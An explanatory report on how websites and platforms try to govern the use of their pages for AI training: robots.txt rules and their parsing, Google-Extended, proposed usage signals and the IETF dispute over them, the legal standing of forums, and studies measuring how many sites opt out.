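# How Websites and Platforms Use Terms of Service and Access Controls to Govern AI Training Data

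## How web pages become training data and where a site can intervene

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Programs called crawlers automatically visit and copy web pages, and AI developers train on the copies. Few site owners agreed to this in advance, and since 2023 many have tried to control whether it happens and on what terms. They publish a robots.txt file asking particular crawlers to stay out of some or all pages. They forbid scraping (automated copying, with or without permission) in their terms of service, the contract a site offers its visitors. Some block crawlers, sell licences or go to court.

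Efforts of this kind are a form of private governance, in which companies, site owners and standards bodies, rather than governments, make and enforce rules. An AI developer makes a rule when it announces which lines of a robots.txt file its crawlers will obey, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, works on the format of those lines. A site that wants to force a stranger to comply has to find a legal claim that a court will accept. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) trace the present conflict to the breakdown of an exchange in which sites gave content away and got acknowledgement and visitors in return. They work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, and worry that rightholders' defences are making the web less open for everyone.

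### The path of a forum post

Suppose someone posts instructions on a public forum for replacing the drum bearing in a washing machine. The forum's server sends the text to any browser that requests the page, and crawlers get it the same way. One likely visitor is CCBot, the crawler run by the non-profit Common Crawl. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, CCBot can find a page through links on other sites, identifies itself with each request, and slows down when a server returns errors. It generally takes a random subset of a site's pages, so whether the post enters the archive in a given month depends partly on chance.

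Common Crawl has published its copies of web pages since the late 2000s, and anyone may download them for free. Its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, gives a total of more than 300 billion pages. The latest batch, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.2 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. CCBot gathered them in two weeks, and about a third came from addresses it had never visited. Each batch includes the servers' raw responses and, separately, the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from them.

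An archive of this size is of little use for training until it is cleaned. The pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots, strips out headers, footers and advertisements and keeps only pages that a classifier identifies as English. Removing exact duplicates cut the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and removing blacklisted spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion.

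Developers of the leading commercial models disclose little about this work, so the best record comes from open projects. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, documented its model family in *Olmo 3* (2025). It started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and kept 9.7 billion, under 4 percent. It sorted these into 24 topics and used a classifier to divide each topic into 20 quality bands. Low bands are dropped and high bands are repeated. One example in the paper discards the bottom 40 percent of the text and repeats the top 5 percent seven times. The classifier's examples of good text came partly from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so a clear post about a washing machine has a fair chance of being kept.

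The post may also reach the model rewritten as questions and answers. Late in Olmo 3's training, developers used a mix of 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 5.9 percent of which came from a synthetic question-and-answer set called Reddit To Flashcards. During training, the model predicts each next token, and its parameters are adjusted when the prediction is wrong. The finished model contains no file of the post that a forum could ask the developer to delete.

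Forums matter more as a source of training data than their number suggests. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used corpora derived from Common Crawl. The domains that supplied the most text were far more likely than the rest to host user-written content, and they included social media sites and forums as well as news sites and encyclopedias.

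### Training, search and user-request crawlers

Common Crawl is one of several routes into training data, because the large developers also run their own crawlers. Each crawler has a name, called a crawler token, which a site can use in robots.txt to set rules for that crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tokens by the purpose each vendor documents.

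| Role | Purpose of the visit | Examples | What refusal costs the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Collect text for a training corpus | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic), CCBot (Common Crawl) | Presence in future training data |
| Search | Index pages so that an AI search tool can find and cite them | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Visibility in AI search answers |
| User request | Fetch one page because a person asked | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User, Perplexity-User | Readers who arrive through an assistant |

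All three kinds may fetch the washing-machine post, even for the same company. GPTBot collects it as possible training material. OAI-SearchBot indexes it so that ChatGPT's search feature can link to it, and ChatGPT-User opens it when a user asks ChatGPT about a noisy drum. A forum that wants readers but objects to training would block GPTBot and allow the other two.

In practice the roles overlap. OpenAI says that when a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use a single crawl for both purposes. It also warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, since a person starts each visit, whereas Anthropic tells sites that they can use the file to block Claude-User. Google's control, Google-Extended, is a token that governs how Google may use the pages its ordinary crawlers fetch, so disallowing it should not reduce crawler visits. Disallowing it keeps a site's pages out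 of both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding with Google Search on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, where a model looks up web pages to support an answer.

Text from web pages may also enter training data through chatbot conversations. When a chatbot fetches a page for a user, the page's text can become part of the conversation. If the chatbot company trains on conversations without screening them, the training data could include text from a site that disallowed GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) raise this possibility in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* but do not measure how often it happens.

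### Where a site can act

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of the internet, held a workshop on these controls. Its report separates declarative mechanisms, such as terms of service and robots.txt, from active ones, such as paywalls. A site enforces active mechanisms itself, but declarative ones work only if whoever is collecting the data reads and follows them.

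The easiest way for a site to intervene is to state a preference in robots.txt before its pages are copied. This works only if the crawler's operator honors the preference, and it applies only to future collection. Anthropic, for example, treats a refusal of ClaudeBot as covering a site's future material. Terms of service can express much more than robots.txt, such as allowing people to read and quote posts but not to train a model on them. Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers don't take such terms into account, though the terms may give a site grounds to sue.

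A site can refuse a connection without the crawler's cooperation. The server, or a network company that stands in front of it, returns an error, demands a login or sets a puzzle meant for humans. These access controls are harder to apply to a crawler that presents itself as an ordinary browser, because it is harder to identify. They can also prevent a crawler from reading the site's stated preference. Anthropic advises against blocking its crawlers by IP address because a crawler that cannot connect cannot read robots.txt.

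A site that can refuse crawlers can also charge for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some news outlets, including the *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse those of other AI companies. A lawsuit is the last point at which a site can intervene. It usually comes after the copying, and it is slow and expensive.

A site's own controls have no effect on copies that have already left its server. A new rule in robots.txt applies to a crawler's next visit, but not to an archive file that thousands of people may already have downloaded. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, said that the organisation cannot edit archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them in its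 public search tools, but does not change the old files.

In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what it already held (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl has responded to such demands by publishing a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives. It started the registry in September 2025 because many downstream users did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). Corpus builders can use the registry to exclude the listed sites, but Common Crawl does not penalize those who ignore it.

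Common Crawl's standing is disputed. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises Alex Reisner's November 2025 investigation in *The Atlantic*, which found millions of paywalled articles in the archive. Many paywalls send the whole article to the browser and then hide it with a script, so a crawler that never runs the script stores the full text. Skrenta replied that CCBot does not log in to sites or use any method designed to evade restrictions, which can be true even of a page whose full text it stored. He also said that one family foundation paid for nearly everything for over fifteen years and that AI companies' recent donations cover a small fraction of costs. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* put the 2023 donations from OpenAI and Anthropic at $250,000 each.

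### Who holds rights in the post

A forum that objects after its pages have been copied therefore needs either the cooperation of whoever holds the copy or a legal claim, and forums are in a weaker legal position than newspapers. A newspaper generally owns the copyright in what its staff write, but the author of the washing-machine post owns the copyright in it from the moment of writing. The forum's terms usually give it only a non-exclusive licence to host, display and often sublicense the text, so the author can still give others the same permission. Reddit's user agreement follows this pattern. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also publishes its users' posts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse them if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

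A forum with a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts can sell access to them, but it generally cannot sue for copyright infringement when others copy them, because US law allows only the owner of an exclusive right to sue. The forum can enforce its terms as a contract, but only against those who agreed to them, and a developer who downloads a post from Common Crawl may never have visited the forum. The user who wrote the post could bring a copyright claim but has little reason to, since in the United States that means registering the work first and then litigating over a few paragraphs. EU law also gives the platform a separate right to prevent the extraction of substantial parts of a database in which it has made a substantial investment.

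Copyright also protects less than people tend to assume. It covers the author's wording and leaves the repair method free for anyone to describe.

### Two tests

Any of these mechanisms can fail in two places, and each calls for different evidence. First, a mechanism may not change what developers collect. Four large AI companies have pledged to support a shared robots.txt signal against training, but Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive objected that they have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). If OpenAI does either, the signal could keep GPTBot out of the forum's logs while OpenAI still obtains the post.

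The second test is whether a mechanism changes what models learn. A model that was not trained on the original post can learn the same repair from a copy on another site or from someone else's description. Copies are common, and the *CuraWeb* figures imply that each distinct document appeared between four and five times on average, counting CCBot's repeat visits. A developer may also collect a page and then remove it before training, a step known as data filtering, which may change what the model learns without changing what is collected.

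Surveys of robots.txt files and terms of service do not by themselves show what developers collect or what models learn. Their usual measure, restricted tokens, is the share of a corpus that comes from sites refusing AI crawlers, so it reflects what sites have asked for. Researchers need server logs or the corpora themselves to see what developers collect. To see what models learn, they have to train or test models with and without the material, which outsiders can do at full scale only where a developer has released its data, as the Allen Institute has.

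## How robots.txt and newer machine-readable signals work

Since 1994, site owners have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to keep out. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, devised it with advice from other site owners because crawlers were overwhelming his website. Search engines adopted it, but it had no formal standard until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and two others. All but Koster work at Google.

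The standard covers how a crawler should read robots.txt, but the file cannot keep anyone out. Koster and colleagues write in the standard that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and advise site owners who need to protect a page to use a password or another security measure. Anyone can read robots.txt, so listing a private folder there reveals its address.

### How a crawler reads the file

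A robots.txt file is a plain text file, always located at /robots.txt on its host. It consists of groups, each of which starts with one or more User-agent lines. These lines contain either a crawler's token or an asterisk, which stands for all crawlers without a group of their own. Allow and Disallow lines follow, each giving the beginning of a path. For example, "Disallow: /members/" covers every page whose path starts with /members/, and "Disallow: /" covers the whole site.

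A crawler first looks in robots.txt for groups that name its token, ignoring case. If it finds any, it combines their rules and ignores the wildcard group. It then compares the page's path with the rules in its group. The longest matching rule applies, regardless of its position in the group, and Allow takes precedence in a tie. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

Suppose the forum with the washing-machine post publishes this file:

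```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/repairs/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /members/
```

Three crawlers that follow the standard would treat the forum's pages as follows.

| Page | Googlebot | GPTBot | CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| /threads/drum-bearing | fetches | fetches | stays out |
| /archive/2019 | stays out | fetches | stays out |
| /archive/repairs/drum-bearing | fetches | fetches | stays out |
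| /members/profile | fetches | stays out | stays out |

CCBot has no group, so the wildcard ban applies to it everywhere. Googlebot ignores the wildcard group because it has its own. Two of Googlebot's rules match the archived repair page, and the Allow rule applies because its path is longer, at 17 characters to the other's 9.

An owner who has already banned every crawler might add a GPTBot group as an extra precaution for members' pages. The new group cancels the wildcard ban for GPTBot, which may now fetch everything outside /members/, probably the opposite of what the owner wanted. To block GPTBot from the whole site, the owner has to write "Disallow: /" in GPTBot's own group or delete the group.

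Programs sometimes interpret the same robots.txt file differently. Mehri and colleagues analysed startups' files with a parser that accepted partial token matches. On five sites, it therefore applied the rules for Applebot, Apple's crawler, to Applebot-Extended, Apple's token for AI training. A parser that compares whole tokens would apply the wildcard rules to Applebot-Extended instead.

If a server answers a request for robots.txt with a code in the 400s, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server returns a code in the 500s or does not respond, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (the standard suggests 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

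These rules can work against a cautious site. A firewall that refuses a crawler's request for robots.txt usually returns a code in the 400s, and the standard then allows the crawler to access the whole site. Mehri and colleagues found seven startup sites that responded this way and, following the standard, counted them as unrestricted. Another eleven returned an ordinary web page at the robots.txt address, which restricts no crawler because it contains no groups.

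### Google-Extended

In 2023 Google introduced Google-Extended, its token for refusing certain uses of pages that Googlebot has fetched. A site that admits every crawler can add two lines:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

A site that disallows the Google-Extended token in robots.txt refuses the use of its content for Gemini training and for grounding in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI. According to Google's documentation, which Search Engine Journal quotes, the token does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Google Search.

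The Google-Extended token does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above search results, or AI Mode, its conversational search, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). Google began testing a separate switch for those features in June 2026, after the UK's competition regulator ordered it to offer one. That switch has no effect on training, according to PPC Land. A forum that wants to stay in ordinary search results while refusing both training and AI summaries therefore needs both controls.

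Google-Extended does not quite match Google's description of robots.txt. Southern (2026) reported in *Google's Illyes* that Google, in an October 2026 video, described robots.txt as a standard for crawling that does not deal with how anyone uses the content. Google-Extended, however, uses the syntax of a crawling rule to state a rule about how content is used.

### What a site cannot express in robots.txt

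A rule in robots.txt addresses a crawler by name, so a site can refuse training alone only if the crawler's operator has given training a separate token. Many operators have not. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that more than a third of the crawler requests it classified in June 2026 came from crawlers with mixed purposes. A site that blocks one of these crawlers to prevent training may also disappear from a search engine. Sites also have to keep their lists of names up to date, because a new training crawler falls under the wildcard rules, which on most sites let it in.

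Robots.txt also has no syntax for a price or a condition. A forum cannot use it to say that a developer may train on its threads for a fee, or may quote them if it links to them.

An author also cannot use robots.txt to protect a single work. Whoever runs the host controls the file, so the person who wrote the washing-machine post cannot add a rule to the forum's robots.txt, and the forum's rules don't apply to copies of the post on other sites. A new rule doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already made, and it may take a day to affect future visits because the standard lets crawlers rely on a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours.

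Robots.txt also gives the server no means of checking who is asking, and any program can send the name GPTBot.

### Signals about use

Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, tried to add purposes to the file in 2025. Its Content-Signal line can carry three labels, each with the value yes or no:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
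Allow: /
```

The label "search" covers indexing pages and showing links with short excerpts. "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model so it can answer a question, and "ai-train" covers training or fine-tuning a model. A site that omits a label, as this one omits "ai-input", neither grants nor refuses permission for that use. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare has since added a "use" label with three levels (immediate, reference and full) for how far an AI service may go in using a page.

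A crawler can comply with RFC 9309 without acting on these newer signals, because the standard lets crawlers ignore lines it does not define. Google's parser discards lines it does not recognise, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026).

The IETF's AI Preferences working group is trying to standardise signals of this kind. In *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), Keller and Thomson define three categories, with the values y and n:

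- "train-ai" means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. It leaves out models used only for other tasks, such as classifying spam.
- "ai-use" means feeding a work to a generative model when the user did not supply it directly. The group has not settled whether pasting a link counts as supplying it.
- "search" means selecting works and sending users to them. Results must link to the original, and any excerpts must serve to help users judge relevance. AI summaries fall outside the category.

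Permission for search overrides the other two categories. A forum that writes "search=y, train-ai=n" still allows a search engine to train a ranking model on its posts, as long as the engine uses the model only for search.

When two statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence, whereas in an ordinary robots.txt group Allow takes precedence in a tie. Small errors can also cause a preference to be ignored. A parser treats any value other than y or n as unknown, so a site that writes "train-ai=no", using Cloudflare's "no" instead of "n", has stated no preference. Nor has a site that writes "ai-train=n", because the IETF's label is "train-ai".

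Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, set out where a site would put these labels. A server could send them in a Content-Usage header with each page or file, which would allow a different preference for every photograph. A site could also add Content-Usage lines to robots.txt, with or without a path:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
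Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

Allow and Disallow would still control what a crawler may fetch, and Content-Usage would state what its operator may do with the content. An archive could therefore copy a site that refuses training. However, the draft keeps the standard's rule about groups, so the forum's file would have the same problem as before. If the forum added "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to its wildcard group, the line would not apply to Googlebot or GPTBot, because each has its own group. Illyes and Thomson also specify that a changed preference applies only after a crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again.

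Kevin Kelley of Anthropic avoids new kinds of line altogether in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft that Kelley submitted to the IETF on 30 October 2026. Kelley's proposal invents a token that belongs to a purpose instead of a crawler. Sasson reproduces the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This disallows training on everything except the press kit, whichever crawler fetched the pages. Existing parsers can read it because it uses only the standard's syntax. A wildcard group never matches the token, so banning all crawlers does not express a training preference.

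### Licence files and signed requests

Other proposals add conditions and prices. Really Simple Licensing, which a coalition of publishers and web companies launched in 2025, adds a License line to robots.txt with the address of a separate file. That file can permit or prohibit uses labelled ai-train, ai-input, ai-index and search, among others, and can specify a type of payment, such as a fee per crawl. *AI.TXT*, an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF), proposes a file at a fixed address where a site would declare its preferences on training, scraping, indexing and caching, along with licence terms, attribution requirements and rules for particular crawlers.

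Chowdhury's terms.txt pairs a file of this kind with a server-side check. The file lists, for each path, whether the site allows, charges for or denies each of five purposes: search, agent, train-ai, archive and research. In Chowdhury's example, a site lets search crawlers read its articles, charges $0.002 a request for training, and refuses training on its premium pages. Longpre and colleagues found that sites trying to stop commercial training often shut out archivists and academics too, and the archive and research categories address this problem.

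To use the system, a crawler signs its request and declares a purpose through Web Bot Auth, another IETF project, in which an operator publishes a cryptographic key that servers use to check who sent a request. The server looks up the rule for the requested path and purpose, then serves the page with a signed receipt, asks for payment or refuses. Chowdhury's prototype, about 600 lines of code, added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request.

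The signature proves which operator declared a purpose and that nobody altered the declaration on the way, but an operator could still declare search and then train on the pages. Chowdhury leaves false declarations to audits and contracts. The system also cannot make anyone sign. A site can require signatures for some paths, but a scraper posing as a browser can still read whatever the site leaves open to the public.

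Several proposals cover the same uses under different labels.

| Proposal | Training | AI answers | Search | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-Signal | ai-train | ai-input | search | yes, no |
| IETF vocabulary | train-ai | ai-use | search | y, n |
| Kelley's token | __usage_ai-training | none | none | Allow or Disallow, by path |
| Really Simple Licensing | ai-train | ai-input | search | permit, prohibit, payment terms |
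| terms.txt | train-ai | agent | search | allow, charge, deny |

A publisher cannot know which machine-readable signals a given developer reads. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, currently recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers in its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

### The dispute at the IETF

An agreed vocabulary would remove much of this duplication, but the IETF is late in delivering one. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, writes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the working group began in early 2025. It was prompted partly by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, and then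 missed the new one. Keller and Thomson's September 2026 draft opens with a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

Most of the disagreement has been over AI answers. Open Future (2026), a European think tank whose co-founder Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary, describes an irreconcilable split in 2025 over a broad category for AI inference, the use of a model after training. The editors kept the category and later renamed it ai-use. A formal last call, the final check for agreement on a draft, then failed to produce consensus. The chairs responded by removing contentious terms and aiming for a minimal version, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026). By November, Cooper reports, participants had nearly settled the definition of training and provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but were still arguing about AI use.

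In a blog post, the IETF argued that preferences about which tools are used would be of little use, because search engines use AI throughout their systems, whatever the user sees. It favoured preferences about purpose. But purposes overlap too. A search page that lists ten links and summarises them both sends readers to the sources and answers in their place.

Publishers want to control AI summaries because they depend on traffic from search. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches made by US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a traditional result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear for different kinds of questions. Still, a publisher who fears losing readers to AI answers gains little from a signal that covers only training.

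A publisher that refuses AI training in general but has sold a licence to one developer needs that contract to override its public signal. Two participants, Bradley Silver and Erin Simon, raised the question of how private agreements should override general preferences, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Under Keller and Thomson's draft, a specific agreement would likely apply despite a general refusal.

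The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, opposes the project. In June 2026 it argued that the proposals would let website operators veto lawful uses, including journalism, archiving, accessibility tools and research that holds governments to account. It pointed out that preference signals could become legally binding in some jurisdictions, as they already can in the EU. It criticized Web Bot Auth more sharply, arguing that once servers can verify every crawler, sites could admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it, which would exclude researchers, archivists and startups that cannot pay.

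EFF was more supportive of such signals in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI and Google told site owners how to opt out of training. It considered scraping for training lawful but thought an automatic way to signal objections would be useful. The two positions are compatible, since a request that developers may decline differs from a standard that courts might enforce.

The objection is stronger against Web Bot Auth than against train-ai. Many sites now protect themselves by blocking crawlers outright, but a site that refuses training with Content-Usage can leave its pages open to every crawler, including the Internet Archive's. Keller and Thomson also state that a recipient may choose whether to follow a preference and that exceptions to copyright still apply. However, their vocabulary has no category for research, so an academic who trains a small generative model to study misinformation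 falls under the same refusal as OpenAI.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged to support Kelley's token as a shared signal. Cooper expects that their backing could make it a de facto standard, although the working group has not adopted it. The companies have until 2027 to act on the pledge, and Sasson found that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet honouring it at the start of November.

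The companies backing the new opt-out token will not all give it the same meaning. Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, so it will also cover grounding in Gemini (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft has let sites limit AI use with NoArchive and NoCache, tags originally meant to control stored copies in search results. It will stop treating them as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, and sites that rely on them will no longer be opted out unless they add the new token.

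Cooper mainly criticizes the companies for leaving out search. Google and Microsoft run almost the whole web search market, and they could have based a search token on the working group's provisional definition. A site could then have accepted search and refused training in a few lines that every crawler could read.

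## How many sites refuse AI training and whether crawlers comply

Sites began refusing AI crawlers soon after the crawlers were named. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) found that half of the popular sites that eventually listed GPTBot in robots.txt did so within 27 days of OpenAI announcing it in August 2023. The median delay for anthropic-ai, a token that Anthropic had never documented, was 209 days.

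Longpre and colleagues measured how much training text the early refusals covered. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to retrieve monthly copies of sites' robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as restricted if its robots.txt fully barred at least one crawler from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. Restricted sites supplied about 1 percent of the text in the training datasets C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024.

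The change was much larger among the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text, where the restricted share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the corpus. News sites changed the most. Those with a full ban supplied nearly 45 percent of the news text in this group, up from 3 percent a year earlier.

These totals overstate what any single developer would have lost by complying, because they count a site as restricted even if it barred only GPTBot. Sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the text in C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic and for Common Crawl, 9.8 percent for Google's AI token and 4.1 percent for Meta. A little-known developer could have obeyed every robots.txt file and lost almost none of the text.

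Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. By April 2024, 45 percent of C4 came from sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use. Many of those clauses targeted scrapers in general, and terms mentioning generative AI became common only in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms and its robots.txt often conflicted.

Cui and colleagues examined the disagreement between terms of service and robots.txt files on about 100 popular sites whose terms explicitly forbid AI training. Only 43 of the sites fully blocked GPTBot, and 20 fully blocked CCBot. Eighteen allowed every training crawler on the researchers' list, including the design magazine *Dwell*, whose robots.txt file admits every crawler to every page.

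Longpre and colleagues forecast that by April 2025 robots.txt would restrict a further 2 to 4 percent of all the text in the three corpora, and a further 7 to 11 percent in the largest sources. But growth in restrictions slowed among popular sites, according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. The share of the largest sites that fully barred an AI crawler by name jumped in late 2023, levelled off at 12 to 14 percent and then dipped. The share among the other sites was 8 to 10 percent.

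Licensing explains part of the dip. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, and many of them belonged to publishers that had signed agreements with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Liu and colleagues counted sites, whereas Longpre and colleagues counted text, so the newer result does not directly refute the forecast. Liu and colleagues also estimated that the software used in the earlier audit misread about a tenth of robots.txt files, so the audit's percentages are best treated as approximate. The software's developers have since fixed the error.

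### Platform defaults

By 2026, a large share of refusals came from website hosting companies, often without the site's owner deciding to refuse. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded that summer, of which about 3.4 million were reachable. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if it barred a named AI crawler from all its pages or carried an explicit signal against training, such as Cloudflare's "ai-train=no". The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

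Most of that gap comes from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that hosts many Czech and Slovak online shops and writes their robots.txt files. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, Shoptet began adding a line that allows search and refuses training, unless the shop owner changes the setting. About 60 percent of Czech Shoptet shops now carry the line, and they account for 78 percent of all Czech opt-outs. Without them, the Czech rate would be 0.84 percent. When Lawenda adjusted for the platform each site uses, 90 percent of the difference between the Czech Republic and Germany disappeared.

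Owners rarely switch on a refusal themselves. Lawenda compared two kinds of platform setting:

| Platform | Setting | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech shops) | Refuses unless the owner changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner must switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, by country |
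| Squarespace | Owner must switch it on | 0.19% |

Artists, who have strong reasons to object to AI training, refuse crawlers more often than other site owners, but less often than one might expect. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, and 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. After an explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. The researchers also examined the websites of more than 1,100 artists. Squarespace, which hosted 293 of them, has a one-click option to refuse AI crawlers, and 17 percent of those artists had turned it on. That is about ninety times the rate Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general.

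Many of the other artists had no setting for refusing AI crawlers. Four of the eight main platforms they used gave them no way to change robots.txt, and two more let them refuse search engines but not AI crawlers. Carbonmade, a portfolio host, barred GPTBot and CCBot for every customer.

Whether a site refuses AI training is therefore poor evidence of whether its owner objects to it. A Shoptet merchant may never have thought about language models, or might like chatbots to know about the shop's products. The platform made the decision for thousands of shops at once, which Lawenda calls delegated consent.

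### Why the rates differ so much

Few young software companies refuse AI training. Mehri and colleagues drew a random sample of startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and read 569 of their sites on 7 October 2026. Eighteen sites, or 3.2 percent, blocked a training crawler on at least one of six common pages, and three blocked an AI search crawler. GPTBot is named in 98 of the sites' robots.txt files, but only 11 sites block it. These companies want to be found, and their websites are mostly marketing and documentation. Mehri and colleagues also run a business that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, though the count is easy to check.

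*State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a report by the scraping vendor Zyte, found that 13.7 percent of the 11,100 popular landing pages it examined name at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. Zyte's own article about the same data, Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, gives a much higher figure in its title. The higher figure presumably includes sites whose general rules don't name AI crawlers but happen to keep them out of some pages, such as an administrator's login.

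The main published rates look like this:

| Study | Sample | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Three training corpora, April 2024 | Full ban on at least one AI-related crawler | 5–7% of text |
| Longpre and colleagues | Largest sources in those corpora, April 2024 | The same | 20–33% of text |
| Liu and colleagues | Sites always in the top 5,000, to October 2024 | Full ban that names an AI crawler | 12–14% of sites |
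| Zyte | Popular landing pages, 2026 | Any mention of an AI crawler | 13.7% of sites |
| Mehri and colleagues | Startups, October 2026 | Training crawler barred from a main page | 3.2% of sites |
| Lawenda | Five national domains, October 2026 | Full ban that names an AI crawler, or a signal against training | 0.70–3.82% of sites |

Much of the variation in opt-out rates comes from differences in site popularity. In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most visited domains opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest of their country's web. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3 percent opted out, compared with 0.70 percent of German sites overall. The rate is higher still among news sites. Lawenda cites a Reuters Institute count in which 48 percent of the leading news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

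Counting text instead of sites widens the gap further. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 sites in a corpus refuse AI training, and those 30 are large newspapers and forums that supply a quarter of the text. Then 3 percent of the sites restrict 25 percent of the text. According to Lawenda, Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern, with restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains with the most text and on 3.4 percent of a random sample. The share of text matters more to a developer, but the share of sites is a better measure of how many owners object.

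The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Cui and colleagues report that more than 7 percent of the 582,281 robots.txt files they collected in April 2024 mention an LLM bot, but their list of bots includes Bingbot and Baiduspider, which are mainly search engine crawlers. GPTBot appeared in 2.3 percent of the files. They also found 74 files, including weather.com's, that tried to refuse crawlers with "Disallow: \*" instead of the standard "Disallow: /", an error that a widely used parser treats as permission to crawl.

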